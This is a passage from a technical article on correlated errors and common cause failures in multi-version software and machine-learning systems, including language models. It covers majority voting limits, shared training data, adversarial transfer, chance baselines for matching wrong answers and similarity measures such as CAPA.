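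These benefits apply to systems that need only one correct version. In a 2-out-of-3 vote, using different methods can even increase the error rate. Suppose three small groups of inputs each make up 0.5% of the total, and a different pair of the methods A, B and C always fails on each group. Each version is then wrong on two groups, or 1% of inputs, but the vote is wrong on all three, or 1.5%. Three copies of any one version would be wrong on only 1%.

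### Why more voters may not help

Condorcet's jury theorem is the usual argument for having many voters. If voters are independent and each is right more than half the time, the majority becomes almost certain to be right as voters are added. When inputs vary in difficulty, the theorem applies to each input separately.

On input x, the share of versions that fail approaches θ(x) as more versions join the vote. If θ(x) is below one half, the majority ends up right, and if it is above one half, the majority ends up wrong. Eckhardt and Lee showed that the majority's error rate therefore approaches:

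Pr(θ > ½) + ½ · Pr(θ = ½)

In other words, the limit is the share of inputs on which a typical version is more likely to be wrong than right, plus half of any exact ties. High average accuracy does not remove this limit. In the following table, 99% of inputs have a θ of 0.001, as before, while the difficulty of the other 1% varies. The last four columns give the expected number of failures per 10,000 inputs:

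| θ on the hard inputs | One version | Vote of 3 | Vote of 21 | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 50 | 35 | 17 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 60 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 0.6 | 70 | 65 | 83 | 100 |

In the last row, three versions do slightly better than one because they outvote each other's occasional failures on easy inputs. Adding more versions makes the system worse, because a larger vote is more likely to be wrong on inputs that most versions get wrong. Eckhardt and Lee found similar cases in which an intermediate number of versions was best. *Odds Law* (Aksu, 2026) likewise proves that the error rate cannot fall below a certain minimum when shared causes of error can make voters more likely to be wrong than right.

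Even if θ never exceeds one half, adding versions can reduce failures slowly. In one of Eckhardt and Lee's hypothetical examples, the average version fails on two inputs in 10,000, and no input causes more than 10% of versions to fail. Getting below one failure in a billion takes 17 versions, whereas the independence formula gives five.

Like Knight and Leveson, Eckhardt and Lee count a failure whenever most versions are wrong, even if the wrong answers differ. Eckhardt and Lee's limit therefore includes some inputs that a vote between classifiers would reject, so the rate of wrong outputs may be lower than that limit.

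### Language models as programmers

Language models have made it easier to produce many versions of a program. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the 1986 experiment using coding agents, systems that let a language model write, run and revise code. They gave the original specification to five agent systems with 23 models between them, including versions of GPT, Claude, Gemini and Qwen. Each model wrote the program in Python, Rust and Pascal. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed the 200 acceptance tests.

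Of these 48 versions, 27 had no failures in a million tests, compared with six of 27 in 1986. But two or more versions failed together on 429 inputs, while only about 115 such inputs would be expected if the versions failed independently.

The main cause was a geometric mistake. Two of the conditions require the program to determine whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many versions calculated the circle that passes through all three points. For a long, flat triangle, that circle is much larger than the smallest one that contains the points, so the program could wrongly conclude that they did not fit. Ron and colleagues attribute most of the errors to weaknesses in the specification, and they found a real ambiguity in two other conditions. But the circle error looks more like a misunderstanding of geometry, as in 1986.

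Changing the language or the agent system did not reliably prevent shared failures. The 21 versions that failed at least once form 210 pairs, and in 121 of these, both versions failed on exactly the same inputs. In 87 of those 121 pairs, the versions came from different agent systems. Thomas (2026) had raised this possibility in *N-version programming moves the goal posts*, noting that language models might share weaknesses just as programmers with similar training do.

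Voting still helped. Ron and colleagues tried every group of three versions and found that a group failed 131 times on average, compared with 387 for a single version. This difference overstates the typical benefit, because one version with 10,469 failures accounts for more than half of the single-version average, and almost any two other versions would outvote it on most of those inputs.

The paper's totals imply that 18 of the 48 versions failed on the same 419 inputs. For this mix of agents, θ on those inputs is therefore about 0.38, and any group of three that includes at least two of the 18 gets them wrong. Larger groups would fail less often, because most versions get these inputs right. If seven more versions had made the same mistake, most would be wrong, and larger groups would fail more often than smaller ones.

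## How correlated model errors become common cause failures

A common cause failure requires a root cause and a coupling factor as well as correlated errors. In machine learning, the root cause is whatever makes a model answer wrongly, and the coupling factor is something the models share that exposes them all to that cause. Correlated errors alone don't establish a common cause failure, because in Eckhardt and Lee's model they arise simply from some inputs being harder than others.

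Safety researchers were slow to study common cause failure in neural networks. *Testing and verification of neural-network-based safety-critical control software* (Zhang and Li, 2019) reviewed 83 papers from 2011 to 2018 and found none that focused on defending against it. Much of the relevant evidence comes from research on ensembles, adversarial attacks and language models, which mostly uses other terms for the problem.

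### Root causes and coupling factors in machine learning

Suppose an annotator labels every handwritten four with a closed top as a nine, and three models learn from those labels. The annotator's mistake is the root cause, and the shared dataset is the coupling factor because it carries the mistake to all three models. Sharing the dataset would not cause this failure if the labels were right.

| Coupling factor | Example of a root cause | Do the wrong answers tend to match? |
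|---|---|---|
| Training data | Consistently wrong labels | Yes |
| Training data | Randomly wrong labels | No |
| Base model or teacher | A false association that the base model or teacher has learned | Yes |
| Architecture and objective | A kind of input that the design handles badly | Sometimes |
| Sensor or prompt | A smeared lens or a missing document | Only if the input points to one wrong answer |
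| Similar decision boundaries | An adversarial input | Less often when there are many classes |
| Retrieval source | A false document | Yes |
| Computing hardware | A faulty circuit | Yes for identical copies, less often for different models |

A root cause that supplies a particular wrong answer tends to make the models agree on that answer. If the cause only removes information, each model has to guess, and their guesses may differ.

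Failures that look different can have the same root cause. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) examined programs that language models had written for the same tasks. On one task, 34 partly correct programs failed the tests in 16 different patterns, but most of the programs relied on the same kind of flawed shortcut. On another task, programs that reserved too much memory all crashed in the same way.

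### Shared training data

When faulty labels enter the dataset, each model learns from them separately, and an affected input then makes several models fail at once.

In *Understanding the Resilience of Neural Network Ensembles against Faulty Training Data*, Chan, Narayanan and colleagues tested this by corrupting datasets and training seven different network designs on each. One dataset contained photographs of 43 types of German traffic sign. When they replaced 30% of its labels at random, four of the seven networks still recognised a 70 km/h sign, so the majority vote was correct. With 50% of the labels wrong, four networks misread the sign, but each gave a different wrong label, so no wrong label could win and a voter could detect the disagreement.

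Chan and colleagues also counted how often the vote failed on images that all seven networks had classified correctly after training on clean data. When 30% of the training labels were wrong, the vote failed on 0.6% of these images in the traffic sign dataset and 17% in CIFAR-10, which contains ten kinds of animals and vehicles. When 50% were wrong, it failed on 8% and 39%. Accepting the most popular label worked about as well as requiring a majority, so they concluded that the models usually did not give the same wrong answer.

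That conclusion applies to random mislabelling, which spreads the wrong labels for each sign over all the other classes. The annotator who labels closed-top fours as nines would teach every network the same mistake. A gap in the data, such as a lack of closed-top fours, could have a similar effect.

Models can make correlated errors even when their datasets are not identical. In *Quantifying Correlations of Machine Learning Models*, Li, Sarna and Lin (2025) used the same method to build eight models of California house prices, leaving a different variable out of each. Errors were most strongly correlated among the models that kept the three most predictive variables (longitude, latitude and median income) and left out a minor one, such as the number of households.

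### A common base model or teacher

Developers often start from a large pretrained model and *fine-tune* it, or train it further for a particular task. If the base model has learned a false association and fine-tuning doesn't correct it, the models built on that base will all share the association and tend to give the same wrong answer.

Li and colleagues fine-tuned several base models on different image datasets and found that a base model that did poorly on one dataset tended to do poorly on the others. This suggests that fine-tuned models inherit general weaknesses from their base. It doesn't show that models with the same base fail together on the same input, because each dataset had its own images.

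*Distillation* trains a student model on the outputs of a teacher model. The teacher's mistakes become the student's training labels, so two students of one teacher learn from data with the same systematic errors. The students may have different architectures and come from different companies. An engineer who chose them for those differences could easily miss the coupling factor.

### Similar architecture and objective

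Models with similar designs can also make correlated errors. Li and colleagues trained several types of model on the same 2,000 CIFAR-10 images. The errors of two convolutional networks were highly correlated, but they correlated only weakly with those of the other types, such as random forests, which combine many decision trees. All the models had the same training data, so the difference probably came from their design. The test used only 500 images and didn't record which wrong labels the models chose, so it is evidence that the networks failed on the same images but not that they gave the same wrong answers.

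The effect of architecture is harder to isolate in language models, because they also have similar training data and objectives. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 yes-or-no questions about events whose outcomes were known, and found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between their errors. The paper suggests that overlapping web data, similar training on human feedback and similar architectures could explain this, but the correlations don't show how much each contributes. Some of the correlation is also unavoidable, because a surprising event makes every reasonable forecast wrong in the same direction.

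### Shared sensors, prompts and documents

A smear on a shared camera lens may lead three classifiers to different guesses, as in the earlier example. But if the smear closes the top of a 4, all three may output 9. Using more varied models doesn't restore the detail missing from the image.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar problem with text. Some of the hardest questions in the test concerned a document, Resolution 368 of 2014, that the prompt did not include. All 15 models failed one of these questions, and all but one failed another. The root cause was the missing document, and the coupling factor was the incomplete prompt that every model received.

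A shared *retrieval source*, a collection of documents that models search before answering, can cause the same problem. If the collection still presents a repealed law as valid, every model that relies on it may give the same outdated answer. If it lacks the relevant law, the models have to guess, as they did without the resolution. Manrique and colleagues recommend basing answers on authoritative sources. This may well make each model more accurate, but it also adds a new coupling factor if all the channels search the same database.

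### Adversarial inputs that transfer

An *adversarial input* is one that an attacker has altered, often very slightly, to make a model fail. If other models have learned similar boundaries between classes, an input altered to fool one model may fool them too, which researchers call *transfer*. The attack is the root cause of these failures, and the similar boundaries are the coupling factor.

An attacker may not need a model to test the attack on. *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* (2017) describes altering an image by adding the difference between the average images of two classes. To attack an image of a four, for example, an attacker could add the average nine minus the average four. This can fool very different models if they all rely on that difference. The paper also gives a task on which adversarial inputs do not transfer between linear and quadratic models, so transfer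 is common but not inevitable.

High accuracy can act as a coupling factor. *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier* (2018) proves, under certain assumptions about the data, that two classifiers with almost no errors must share some adversarial alterations. The guarantee for fooling both is only 2δ weaker than the guarantee for fooling one, where δ is an upper limit on the probability that they disagree. This difference is small because two very accurate classifiers rarely disagree.

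Making several models give the same wrong answer is harder than making them all fail. *Evaluating Adversarial Attacks on ImageNet* (2021) distinguishes targeted transfer, in which the second model outputs the wrong class that the attacker intended, from untargeted transfer, in which any wrong class counts. On ImageNet, a large image dataset, targeted transfer succeeds far less often. *Adversarial Examples on Object Recognition* (2020) cites a large study in which targeted examples did not transfer between architectures at all, and *A Survey on Transferability of Adversarial Examples across Deep Neural Networks* (2023) also describes targeted transfer as much harder. This gives a voter some protection when there are many classes, but none when there are only two.

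### Shared computing hardware

A damaged chip can corrupt the calculations of every model that runs on it. Gujarati, Gopalakrishnan and Pattabiraman (2020), in *N-Version Programming for ML Components*, modelled this mathematically. They began with published measurements of a speech recogniser whose accuracy, after x permanent hardware faults, is roughly:

Accuracy (%) = 77.4 · e^(−0.11x)

Ten faults would therefore reduce its accuracy from 77% to about 26%. The researchers then imagined up to 64 versions of the recogniser, each with one part identical in all versions and one part that differs. In their model, a fault can disable all the identical parts together if the versions run one after another, but failures are independent if they run concurrently. Concurrent systems were generally more reliable, although some sequential ones did better once there were enough faults.

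Gujarati and colleagues left it to future work to determine whether real networks divide into parts this way. Their model also represents only whether a version fails, not what it outputs. A fault that corrupted identical copies in the same way would make them give the same wrong answer, but it would probably affect different networks differently.

### How often language models make the same mistake

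Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, studied over 350 models and measured how often two of them chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong. Their data came from two public leaderboards of multiple-choice questions:

| | Helm | HuggingFace |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 71 | 349 |
| Questions | 14,042 | 12,032 |
| Answer options | 4 | 3 to 10, usually 10 |
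| Mean agreement when both models were wrong | 60% | 42.3% |
| Agreement expected from random choice among wrong options | 33.3% | 12.7% |
| Pairs that agreed more than random choice predicts | 97.5% | 100% |

In regressions that held other factors constant, two models on HuggingFace agreed 6.6 percentage points more often if they came from the same company and 7.6 points more often if they shared a base architecture. Models of similar size also agreed more. On Helm, where architectures are often secret, coming from the same company added only 2.2 points.

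More accurate models agreed on their errors more often, even when they had no known connection. According to the regressions, two models each one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed about 5 points more often on HuggingFace and 14 points more often on Helm. Choosing the best model from each of several companies therefore gives less protection against shared errors than it appears to.

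Two Llama models, one of which added vision to a related text model, gave the same wrong answer to 97% of the questions they both missed. For Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3, the figure was 99.87%, although Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated link between them. An engineer relying on public information would have treated these two as separate designs.

The researchers also used one model's answers to mark another's, which resembles a two-channel comparator. The marking model overstated the accuracy of weaker models because it accepted wrong answers that matched its own. This effect was especially strong when both models came from the same company.

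In a third dataset, 20 models rated how well applicants' résumés fitted various jobs. Kim and colleagues simulated 20 employers that each interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If the employers had chosen at random, about 0.3% of applicants would have received no interview. When each employer instead used a randomly chosen language model to rank applicants, about 20% received none. Some of them may have been poor candidates, so not every rejection was necessarily an error.

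The regressions show which kinds of model err alike, but not why. Kim and colleagues note that some wrong options are closer to the right answer than others, and some questions are harder. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) found no clear effect of model family when 15 small models estimated numerical quantities. The models' errors were still correlated at about 0.65 by measures that limit the influence of extreme values. The paper says similar training text, the questions themselves and mistakes in the answer key could all produce such correlations.

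### Fifteen models and a majority vote

The Colombian law test shows how shared errors affect a vote. Manrique and colleagues gave 15 models 305 four-option multiple-choice questions without internet search. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. If this average includes questions that only one model missed, those questions raised it, because a lone wrong answer counts as 100% agreement.

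| | Share of questions answered correctly |
|---|---|
| Average model | 74.6% |
| Majority vote of all 15 | 84.3% |
| Best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90.5% |
| At least one of the 15 | 98.4% |

The vote did better than the average model but worse than the best four. Weaker models outnumbered the strongest ones, but that alone doesn't explain the result. If models with these accuracies had made independent errors, the majority would have been right about 98% of the time.

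The researchers examined the only five questions that every model got wrong. The right answer to two was "both" or "none", but models tended to choose a more specific option. One depended on the missing resolution, one was ambiguous, and one concerned a contested legal doctrine. The failures therefore did not all share a root cause, and some may reflect badly designed questions more than weak models.

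Manrique and colleagues also grouped the models by how often they gave the same answer. Claude Opus 4.5 was closer to Gemini than to Claude Sonnet 4.5, which they took as a sign that ability matters more than the provider. But their measure includes correct answers, so two accurate models will often agree even if their errors are unrelated. Kim and colleagues avoided this problem by counting only questions that both models got wrong.

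A majority vote among a few models can also do worse than the best of them. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) tested all 455 possible groups of three from a set of 15 models. On a hard multiple-choice test, the majority vote scored on average 10 points below the group's best member.

### What pairwise correlations leave out

Engineers might hope to estimate a system's risk by measuring the error correlation, ρ, for each pair of models. Chen proves that this cannot work in general for three or more models. The proof compares two groups with the same error rates and the same pairwise correlations. In each group, three models answer four equally likely questions:

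| Question | Wrong models in the first group | Wrong models in the second group |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | 1, 2 and 3 |
| 2 | 1 and 2 | 1 only |
| 3 | 1 and 3 | 2 only |
| 4 | 2 and 3 | 3 only |

In both groups, each model is wrong on two of the four questions, and each pair is wrong together on one. Every pair therefore looks independent, with a ρ of 0. But in the first group the three models are never all wrong on the same question, while in the second they are all wrong on one of the four.

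Which of the two groups is more dangerous depends on the voting rule. If the questions have yes-or-no answers, a 2-out-of-3 vote is wrong on three of the four questions for the first group and on only one for the second. If the system instead acts only when all three models agree, it never accepts a wrong answer from the first group but accepts one from the second.

### Measuring the all-wrong rate

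The *all-wrong rate*, w, is the share of inputs on which every model in a group is wrong. A vote that picks one of the models' answers must fail on these inputs, so its accuracy cannot exceed 1 − w.

Chen measured w for 67 models from 21 providers on open-ended mathematics problems from the MATH-500 test. All 67 models were wrong on 17 of 330 problems, or 5.2%, so no method of choosing among their answers could have exceeded 94.8% accuracy. The best single model was right on 83.6%.

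To see whether pairwise correlations could explain this, Chen built a statistical model in which each language model has a hidden score on every problem and is wrong when its score is too low. The scores follow a bell curve, and Chen set their correlations to match how often each pair was wrong together. The statistical model predicted that all the language models would be wrong on about 2.3% of the problems, or between seven and eight problems instead of 17.

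The correlations between hidden scores averaged 0.78, while the ordinary error correlation, ρ, averaged 0.53. Using ρ in place of the hidden correlation would have given a predicted rate of 0.16% and made the gap look 32 times as large as the model predicted. Chen made this mistake in an earlier version of the analysis.

The remaining gap is uncertain because it is based on 17 problems. The 95% confidence interval for w runs from 3.0% to 8.1%. The measured correlations also could not all hold at once in a bell-curve model, so Chen adjusted them, which may have widened the gap slightly.

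The gap grew with the number of models. Pairs had no gap, by construction. For all 67 models, the gap reached a factor of about 2.5 in a simpler prediction that used one average correlation. Chen's result therefore matters more for large pools than for a three-channel system.

### Comparison with the beta factor

Chen explains the gap with a *common-shock model*. On a fraction π of inputs, all the models fail together. On the rest, each fails independently with probability a. For m models, the all-wrong rate is then:

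w = π + (1 − π) · aᵐ

As m increases, the second term shrinks towards zero, leaving π, which plays the same role as βp, the beta factor model's term for all components failing at once. The bell-curve model has no such term, so its predicted probability that all the models are wrong keeps falling towards zero as the pool grows.

The best model on MATH-500 got 54 problems wrong, including the 17 that every model got wrong. If all 17 were due to shared causes, that model's β would be about 31%, which is higher than any value Hauge and colleagues suggested for valves and detectors. The same 17 problems would be a smaller fraction of a weaker model's errors.

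But the 17 problems do not establish a shared cause. Some may be so hard that every model fails for its own reasons (θ close to 1, in Eckhardt and Lee's terms). On others, the answer key may be wrong, or the grading program may have failed to recognise correct answers. Chen acknowledges that automatic grading is sensitive to how it extracts answers, and had to re-grade the results after an earlier program misread some of the longer answers. Such mistakes on only a few problems would close much of the gap. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, an audit of a different set of questions flagged 5.5% as possibly having errors in the answer key.

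### Being all wrong without agreeing

Chen's all-wrong rate, w, measures how often every model fails, whether or not their answers match. On an open-ended mathematics problem, 67 models could give 67 different wrong answers, and a voter would reject them all. A vote could therefore produce wrong outputs at a much lower rate than w.

A majority vote can fail much more often than all of its models are wrong at once, because a wrong option needs only enough votes to win. In the Colombian law test, all 15 models were wrong on 1.6% of questions, but the majority vote failed to give the right answer on 15.7%.

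The format of the questions affects both quantities. Chen gave models graduate-level science questions from the GPQA-Diamond test. In multiple-choice form, there was no question among 130 that all 52 models got wrong, partly because at least one model in a large pool is likely to guess correctly. When Chen removed the options, there were 10 questions among 79 (12.7%) that all 18 models got wrong. The two runs used different sets of models, so the format may not account for the whole difference.

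Fewer answer options make it less likely that every model will be wrong but more likely that wrong answers will match, and with only two options, wrong answers always match. *The Digital Afterlife of Empires* (2026) asked four language models yes-or-no questions about the features of 300 writing systems. All four gave the same wrong answer to 172 of the 3,000 questions (5.7%), and even a rule requiring unanimity would have accepted those answers.

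## Agreement on a wrong answer by coincidence

Two models can also give the same wrong answer without a shared cause. Each makes occasional errors for its own reasons, so both will sometimes err on the same input, and some of those errors will happen to produce the same label. Engineers can calculate how often this should happen by chance and compare that with the observed rate.

### A term without a standard definition

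*Spurious agreement* here means that models give the same wrong answer by coincidence, with no shared cause. This is a working definition, because no standard or paper appears to define the term.

Existing terms for matching wrong answers cover both coincidences and errors with a shared cause. *Experiments in fault tolerant software reliability*, which reports tests of 20 versions of one program, calls these answers "identical-and-wrong" responses. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use the term *false agreement* when two models accept the same false claim.

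Statisticians use "spurious" for two kinds of correlation, according to *A causation coefficient and taxonomy of correlation/causation relationships* (2017). In the first, a hidden common cause makes two quantities vary together although neither affects the other. In the second, the quantities are unrelated and only seem correlated because the sample is small. Spurious agreement between models is like the second kind, because agreement on a wrong answer through a hidden common cause would be a common cause failure.

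### Four combinations of cause and answer

Whether two models failed for the same reason is a separate question from whether their answers match. In each of these examples, two models misread a 4:

| | Same wrong answer | Different wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Shared cause | Both learned from data in which an annotator had labelled closed-top fours as nines, and both answer 9. | A smear on a shared lens hides part of the digit, and the models guess 9 and 7. |
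| Separate causes | One model saw few closed-top fours in training, and the other handles thick pen strokes badly. This 4 has a closed top and thick strokes, and both models answer 9. | The same two weaknesses lead one model to answer 9 and the other to answer 1. |

The two examples with a shared cause are common cause failures. Spurious agreement occurs when separate causes lead to the same wrong answer.

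Spurious agreement is as repeatable as a classifier's other errors, so running the models on this image of a 4 again cannot show whether their agreement was spurious. Such agreement is a coincidence because one image happened to have both of the features that cause errors.

### Correct answers for a bad reason

Models can also agree on the right answer for a bad reason. Suppose every image of a 4 in the training data came from a scanner that leaves a grey border. The models may learn to recognise the border instead of the digit, and they will be right as long as only 4s come from that scanner. Machine-learning researchers often call the link between the border and the label a *spurious correlation*, but the models' agreement is not spurious agreement, because their answers are correct. Their agreement hides a fault that could become a common cause failure, since they may all answer 4 the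 first time that scanner produces an image of a 9.

Language models can have similar weaknesses, such as favouring an option because of its position. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, Ding (2026) shuffled the options in multiple-choice science questions and found that part of the consistency in models' answers came from the options' positions. Two models that both favour option C would tend to agree on C whether or not it is right.

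### Errors in the answer key

Some apparent joint errors are mistakes in a test's answer key. If the key labels an image of a 4 as a 9, every model that correctly answers 4 is counted as making the same error.

A few such mistakes in the answer key can create many more apparent coincidences than real ones. Suppose the key is wrong for one image in 1,000 when engineers test the three digit classifiers from the earlier example, each of which misreads 1% of images. Each model's measured error rate rises to only about 1.1%. But on almost all of the images with a wrong key, at least two models give the right answer, and the test records a wrong majority. This adds about 1,000 apparent wrong majorities per million images, whereas independent errors would produce about 33.

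Faulty grading programs can have the same effect, and may have done so in Chen's study of mathematics problems. Ding also names flawed questions as a possible source of shared errors. An answer key can hide real errors too. If the annotator who mislabelled the training images also labelled the test images, the test will count the models' shared answer of 9 as correct.

Researchers can confirm some shared errors without an answer key. Gorbett and colleagues gave models pairs of claims in which exactly one is true, such as that 61 is smaller than 72 and that 61 is larger than 72. A model that accepts both claims must be wrong about one of them, so two models that both accept the same pair share an error. The method misses cases in which both models accept the false claim and reject the true one. It therefore finds few shared errors when models rarely contradict themselves.

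### The chance baseline

The *chance baseline* is the rate of same-wrong agreement expected if the models erred independently at their observed error rates. For two models with error rates p₁ and p₂, it takes three steps to derive:

1. Both models are wrong with probability p₁p₂.
2. When both are wrong, their answers match with some probability q.
3. They therefore give the same wrong answer with probability p₁p₂q.

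The probability q that two models give the same wrong label when both are wrong depends on the number of classes, K, and on how the errors are spread over them. Every input has K−1 wrong labels. If the second model is equally likely to give any of them, whichever one the first model gives, then q = 1/(K−1). This is 1/9 for ten digits and 1 for two classes, where there is only one wrong label.

If questions have different numbers of options, q is the average of 1/(K−1) over the questions. Kim and colleagues calculated their 12.7% figure for chance agreement on HuggingFace this way. Over 80% of the questions had ten options. Those questions alone would give 11.1%, but the ones with fewer options raised the average.

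Real errors rarely spread evenly. Suppose that when the first model is wrong, it gives label j with probability aⱼ, and that the second does so with probability bⱼ. Then:

q = Σⱼ aⱼbⱼ

If two models each misread fours as nines in half of their errors on fours, and the other eight wrong labels share the rest equally, q is 0.5² + 8 × 0.0625², or about 0.28, which is two and a half times the value for an even spread. Models with different error patterns can match less often. If one misreads fours only as nines and the other only as sevens, q is zero.

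*Reliability of Voting in Fault-Tolerant Software Systems for Small Output Spaces* (McAllister, Sun and Vouk, 1987) derives a baseline for independently written programs by assuming that errors are spread evenly over the wrong outputs, which it calls the "best case". It explains that if most errors produce the same wrong output, a system with many possible outputs behaves as if it had only a few. In the example of the fours, q is 0.28, about what an even spread over three or four wrong labels would give.

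### How often the vote is wrong by coincidence

With ten classes and errors spread evenly over the nine wrong labels, a given pair of the three digit classifiers gives the same wrong label with probability 0.01 × 0.01 × 1/9, or on about 11 images in a million. There are three pairs, so a 2-out-of-3 vote outputs a wrong label on about 33 images in a million. This rises to about 84 if half the errors fall on one wrong label, as in the example of the fours, and to about 300 if there are only two classes.

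Shared causes can easily produce more wrong majorities than these coincidences do. If β is 5%, shared causes make all three models fail together with probability 0.05 × 0.01, or on 500 images in a million. If the models give the same wrong label each time, this adds about 500 wrong majorities, which is 15 times the number from coincidence with ten classes but less than twice the number with two.

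The comparison also depends on how accurate the models are. A coincidence requires two separate errors, so its rate falls with the square of the error rate, while the rate of shared failures falls only in proportion to it. The following table gives the number of wrong majorities per million images:

| Error rate of each model | Coincidences with ten classes | Coincidences with two classes | Shared failures if β is 5% |
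|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3,300 | 28,000 | 5,000 |
| 1% | 33 | 300 | 500 |
| 0.1% | 0.3 | 3 | 50 |

The coincidence figures assume that errors are independent and spread evenly. If that is roughly right, a wrong majority is probably a coincidence among mediocre yes-or-no classifiers, but probably not among accurate classifiers with many classes.

Shared failures also make unanimous answers much less trustworthy. McAllister and colleagues derived a formula for the probability that an answer is correct when a given number of independent versions agree on it. By this formula, a two-to-one majority of the three digit classifiers is wrong about once in 880 times, and a unanimous answer about once in 79 million. If β is 5%, the two-to-one figure hardly changes, but a unanimous answer is wrong about once in 1,900 times.

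Doran and Reif's two convolutional networks gave the same wrong digit on 24 test images. Independent errors would produce an average of about 0.02 such images if they were spread evenly across the nine wrong digits, and at most 0.16 if they were not.

### When errors are correlated

If two models do not err independently, the probability that both are wrong is:

P(both wrong) = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1−p₁)p₂(1−p₂))

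This follows from the definition of correlation. If each model's result is 1 when it is wrong and 0 when it is right, the probability that both are wrong is the average of the product of their results. That equals the product of their averages plus their covariance. The covariance is ρ times the product of the two standard deviations, and a result with average p has a standard deviation of √(p(1−p)).

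The term p₁p₂ is the joint failure rate if the models err independently. The other term is the excess due to correlation, which is negative if the models tend to err on different inputs.

A very small correlation between errors can double the joint failure rate of accurate models. With error rates of 1%, independent models would fail together at a rate of p₁p₂ = 0.0001. Correlation adds 0.0099ρ, so a ρ of about 0.01 doubles the rate. With error rates of 30%, doubling the rate takes a ρ of about 0.43.

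Gorbett and colleagues found that reducing the correlation between models did little to reduce joint errors when error rates were high. They compared 15 models' judgements of true and false claims, which they read from the models' internal activity. Pairing models from different families instead of the same one lowered the average correlation (ρ) from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another reading method, ρ also fell, but the share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. Correlation accounted for only about half of the joint errors, and the rest reflected the models' individual error rates.

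The error rates also limit how much the errors can overlap. In an example from the same paper, one model is wrong on 10% of claims and the other on 5%. Both would be wrong on 0.5% of claims if their errors were independent, and on 5% if the errors overlapped completely. With complete overlap, the less accurate model catches none of the other's errors, but ρ is only about 0.69 because the less accurate model also makes errors that the other doesn't.

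Joint failures can exceed the chance baseline even without a clear shared cause. In the earlier example of the smudged digits, a 2-out-of-3 vote would output a wrong label on about 330 images in a million instead of 33, yet a smudge is a borderline case of a shared cause. Exceeding the baseline is therefore evidence that errors are correlated, but it doesn't prove a common cause failure.

### Correcting a similarity score for chance

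A vote fails at the uncorrected rate, whatever made the answers match. But researchers who compare pairs of models with different accuracies need to know how much of each pair's agreement exceeds what chance would produce. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, introduced a measure for this called CAPA:

CAPA = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

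Observed agreement is the share of questions to which both models give the same answer, whether right or wrong. (If the models' output probabilities are available, it is the probability that answers drawn from the two models would match.) For questions with K options, expected agreement is:

(1−p₁)(1−p₂) + p₁p₂/(K−1)

CAPA's expected agreement is the probability that two independent models are both right plus the probability that they give the same wrong answer, assuming errors are spread evenly over the wrong options. A CAPA of 0 means the models agree as often as independent models with the same accuracies would, and a positive value means they agree more often.

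Suppose two models each answer 80% of four-option questions correctly. Both are right on 70% of the questions, give the same wrong answer on 6% and give different wrong answers on 4%. Their observed agreement is 76% and their expected agreement is about 65%, so CAPA is about 0.31. An older measure, *error consistency*, depends only on whether the models are both right or both wrong, so it also counts the 4% as agreement and comes to about 0.38. Two models that failed on exactly the same questions would get its top score of 1, even if their wrong answers never matched.

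Goel and colleagues applied CAPA to 130 language models on two multiple-choice benchmarks. They sorted the models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those in its group from other developers. CAPA was higher among more accurate models, especially those trained to follow instructions. This agrees with the regressions by Kim and colleagues, but both studies predate today's models.

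Difficulty did not seem to explain the trend, because similarity was only slightly higher on harder questions. But a question of average difficulty can have one especially plausible wrong option. CAPA assumes that errors spread evenly over the wrong options, so it counts any extra agreement on that option as similarity between the models.

### Estimating the baseline from other models

In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) measured how popular each wrong answer was rather than assuming that all were equally popular. They gave 38 models questions from ten benchmarks and collected five answers per question from each model. For each pair of models, they measured how often both gave the same wrong answer in cases where at least one was wrong.

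They calculated the expected rate in three steps:

1. For each question, take the wrong answers from the other 36 models and find the probability that two drawn at random match.
2. Average this probability over the questions to estimate q.
3. Multiply q by p₁p₂/(p₁ + p₂ − p₁p₂), the probability that two independent models are both wrong when at least one is.

Suppose ten other models answered a four-option question wrongly, with eight choosing B, one C and one D. Two of these answers drawn at random match with probability (8 × 7)/(10 × 9), or about 0.62. If wrong answers were spread evenly over the three wrong options, the probability would be 0.33. If the pair being tested both choose B, their agreement is less surprising than it would be with an even spread.

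Tieman and Markou found that different models' wrong answers matched up to 3.2 times as often as they would if wrong answers were evenly spread. When they corrected for chance as CAPA does, but with their own baseline, the scores were lower than CAPA's but ranked the pairs of models in almost the same order. The choice of baseline therefore affects how large the excess agreement appears more than which models appear most alike.

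Even with this stricter baseline, models shared more wrong answers than expected. Some of the excess could be due to differences in difficulty between questions, because the third step assumes that each model is equally likely to err on every question.

Another of their results suggests that shared errors also depend on the models themselves. Tieman and Markou collected the models' responses to unrelated chat prompts and measured how well each pair's responses compressed together, which indicates how much structure the texts share. On all ten benchmarks, pairs whose responses shared less structure also shared fewer wrong answers, after controls for accuracy and similarity of meaning. If all the shared errors were coincidences, responses to chat prompts should not predict them.

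The relationship was modest, with an average correlation of −0.22, which weakened to −0.11 with a different model for measuring similarity of meaning. Still, groups of five models chosen for having little structure in common gave a wrong majority answer to 11.4% of questions, compared with 12.7% for groups of similar ability.

### What a baseline can hide

Every baseline treats some pattern of errors as chance, and it can mislead if that pattern has another explanation:

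| Baseline | What it treats as chance | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
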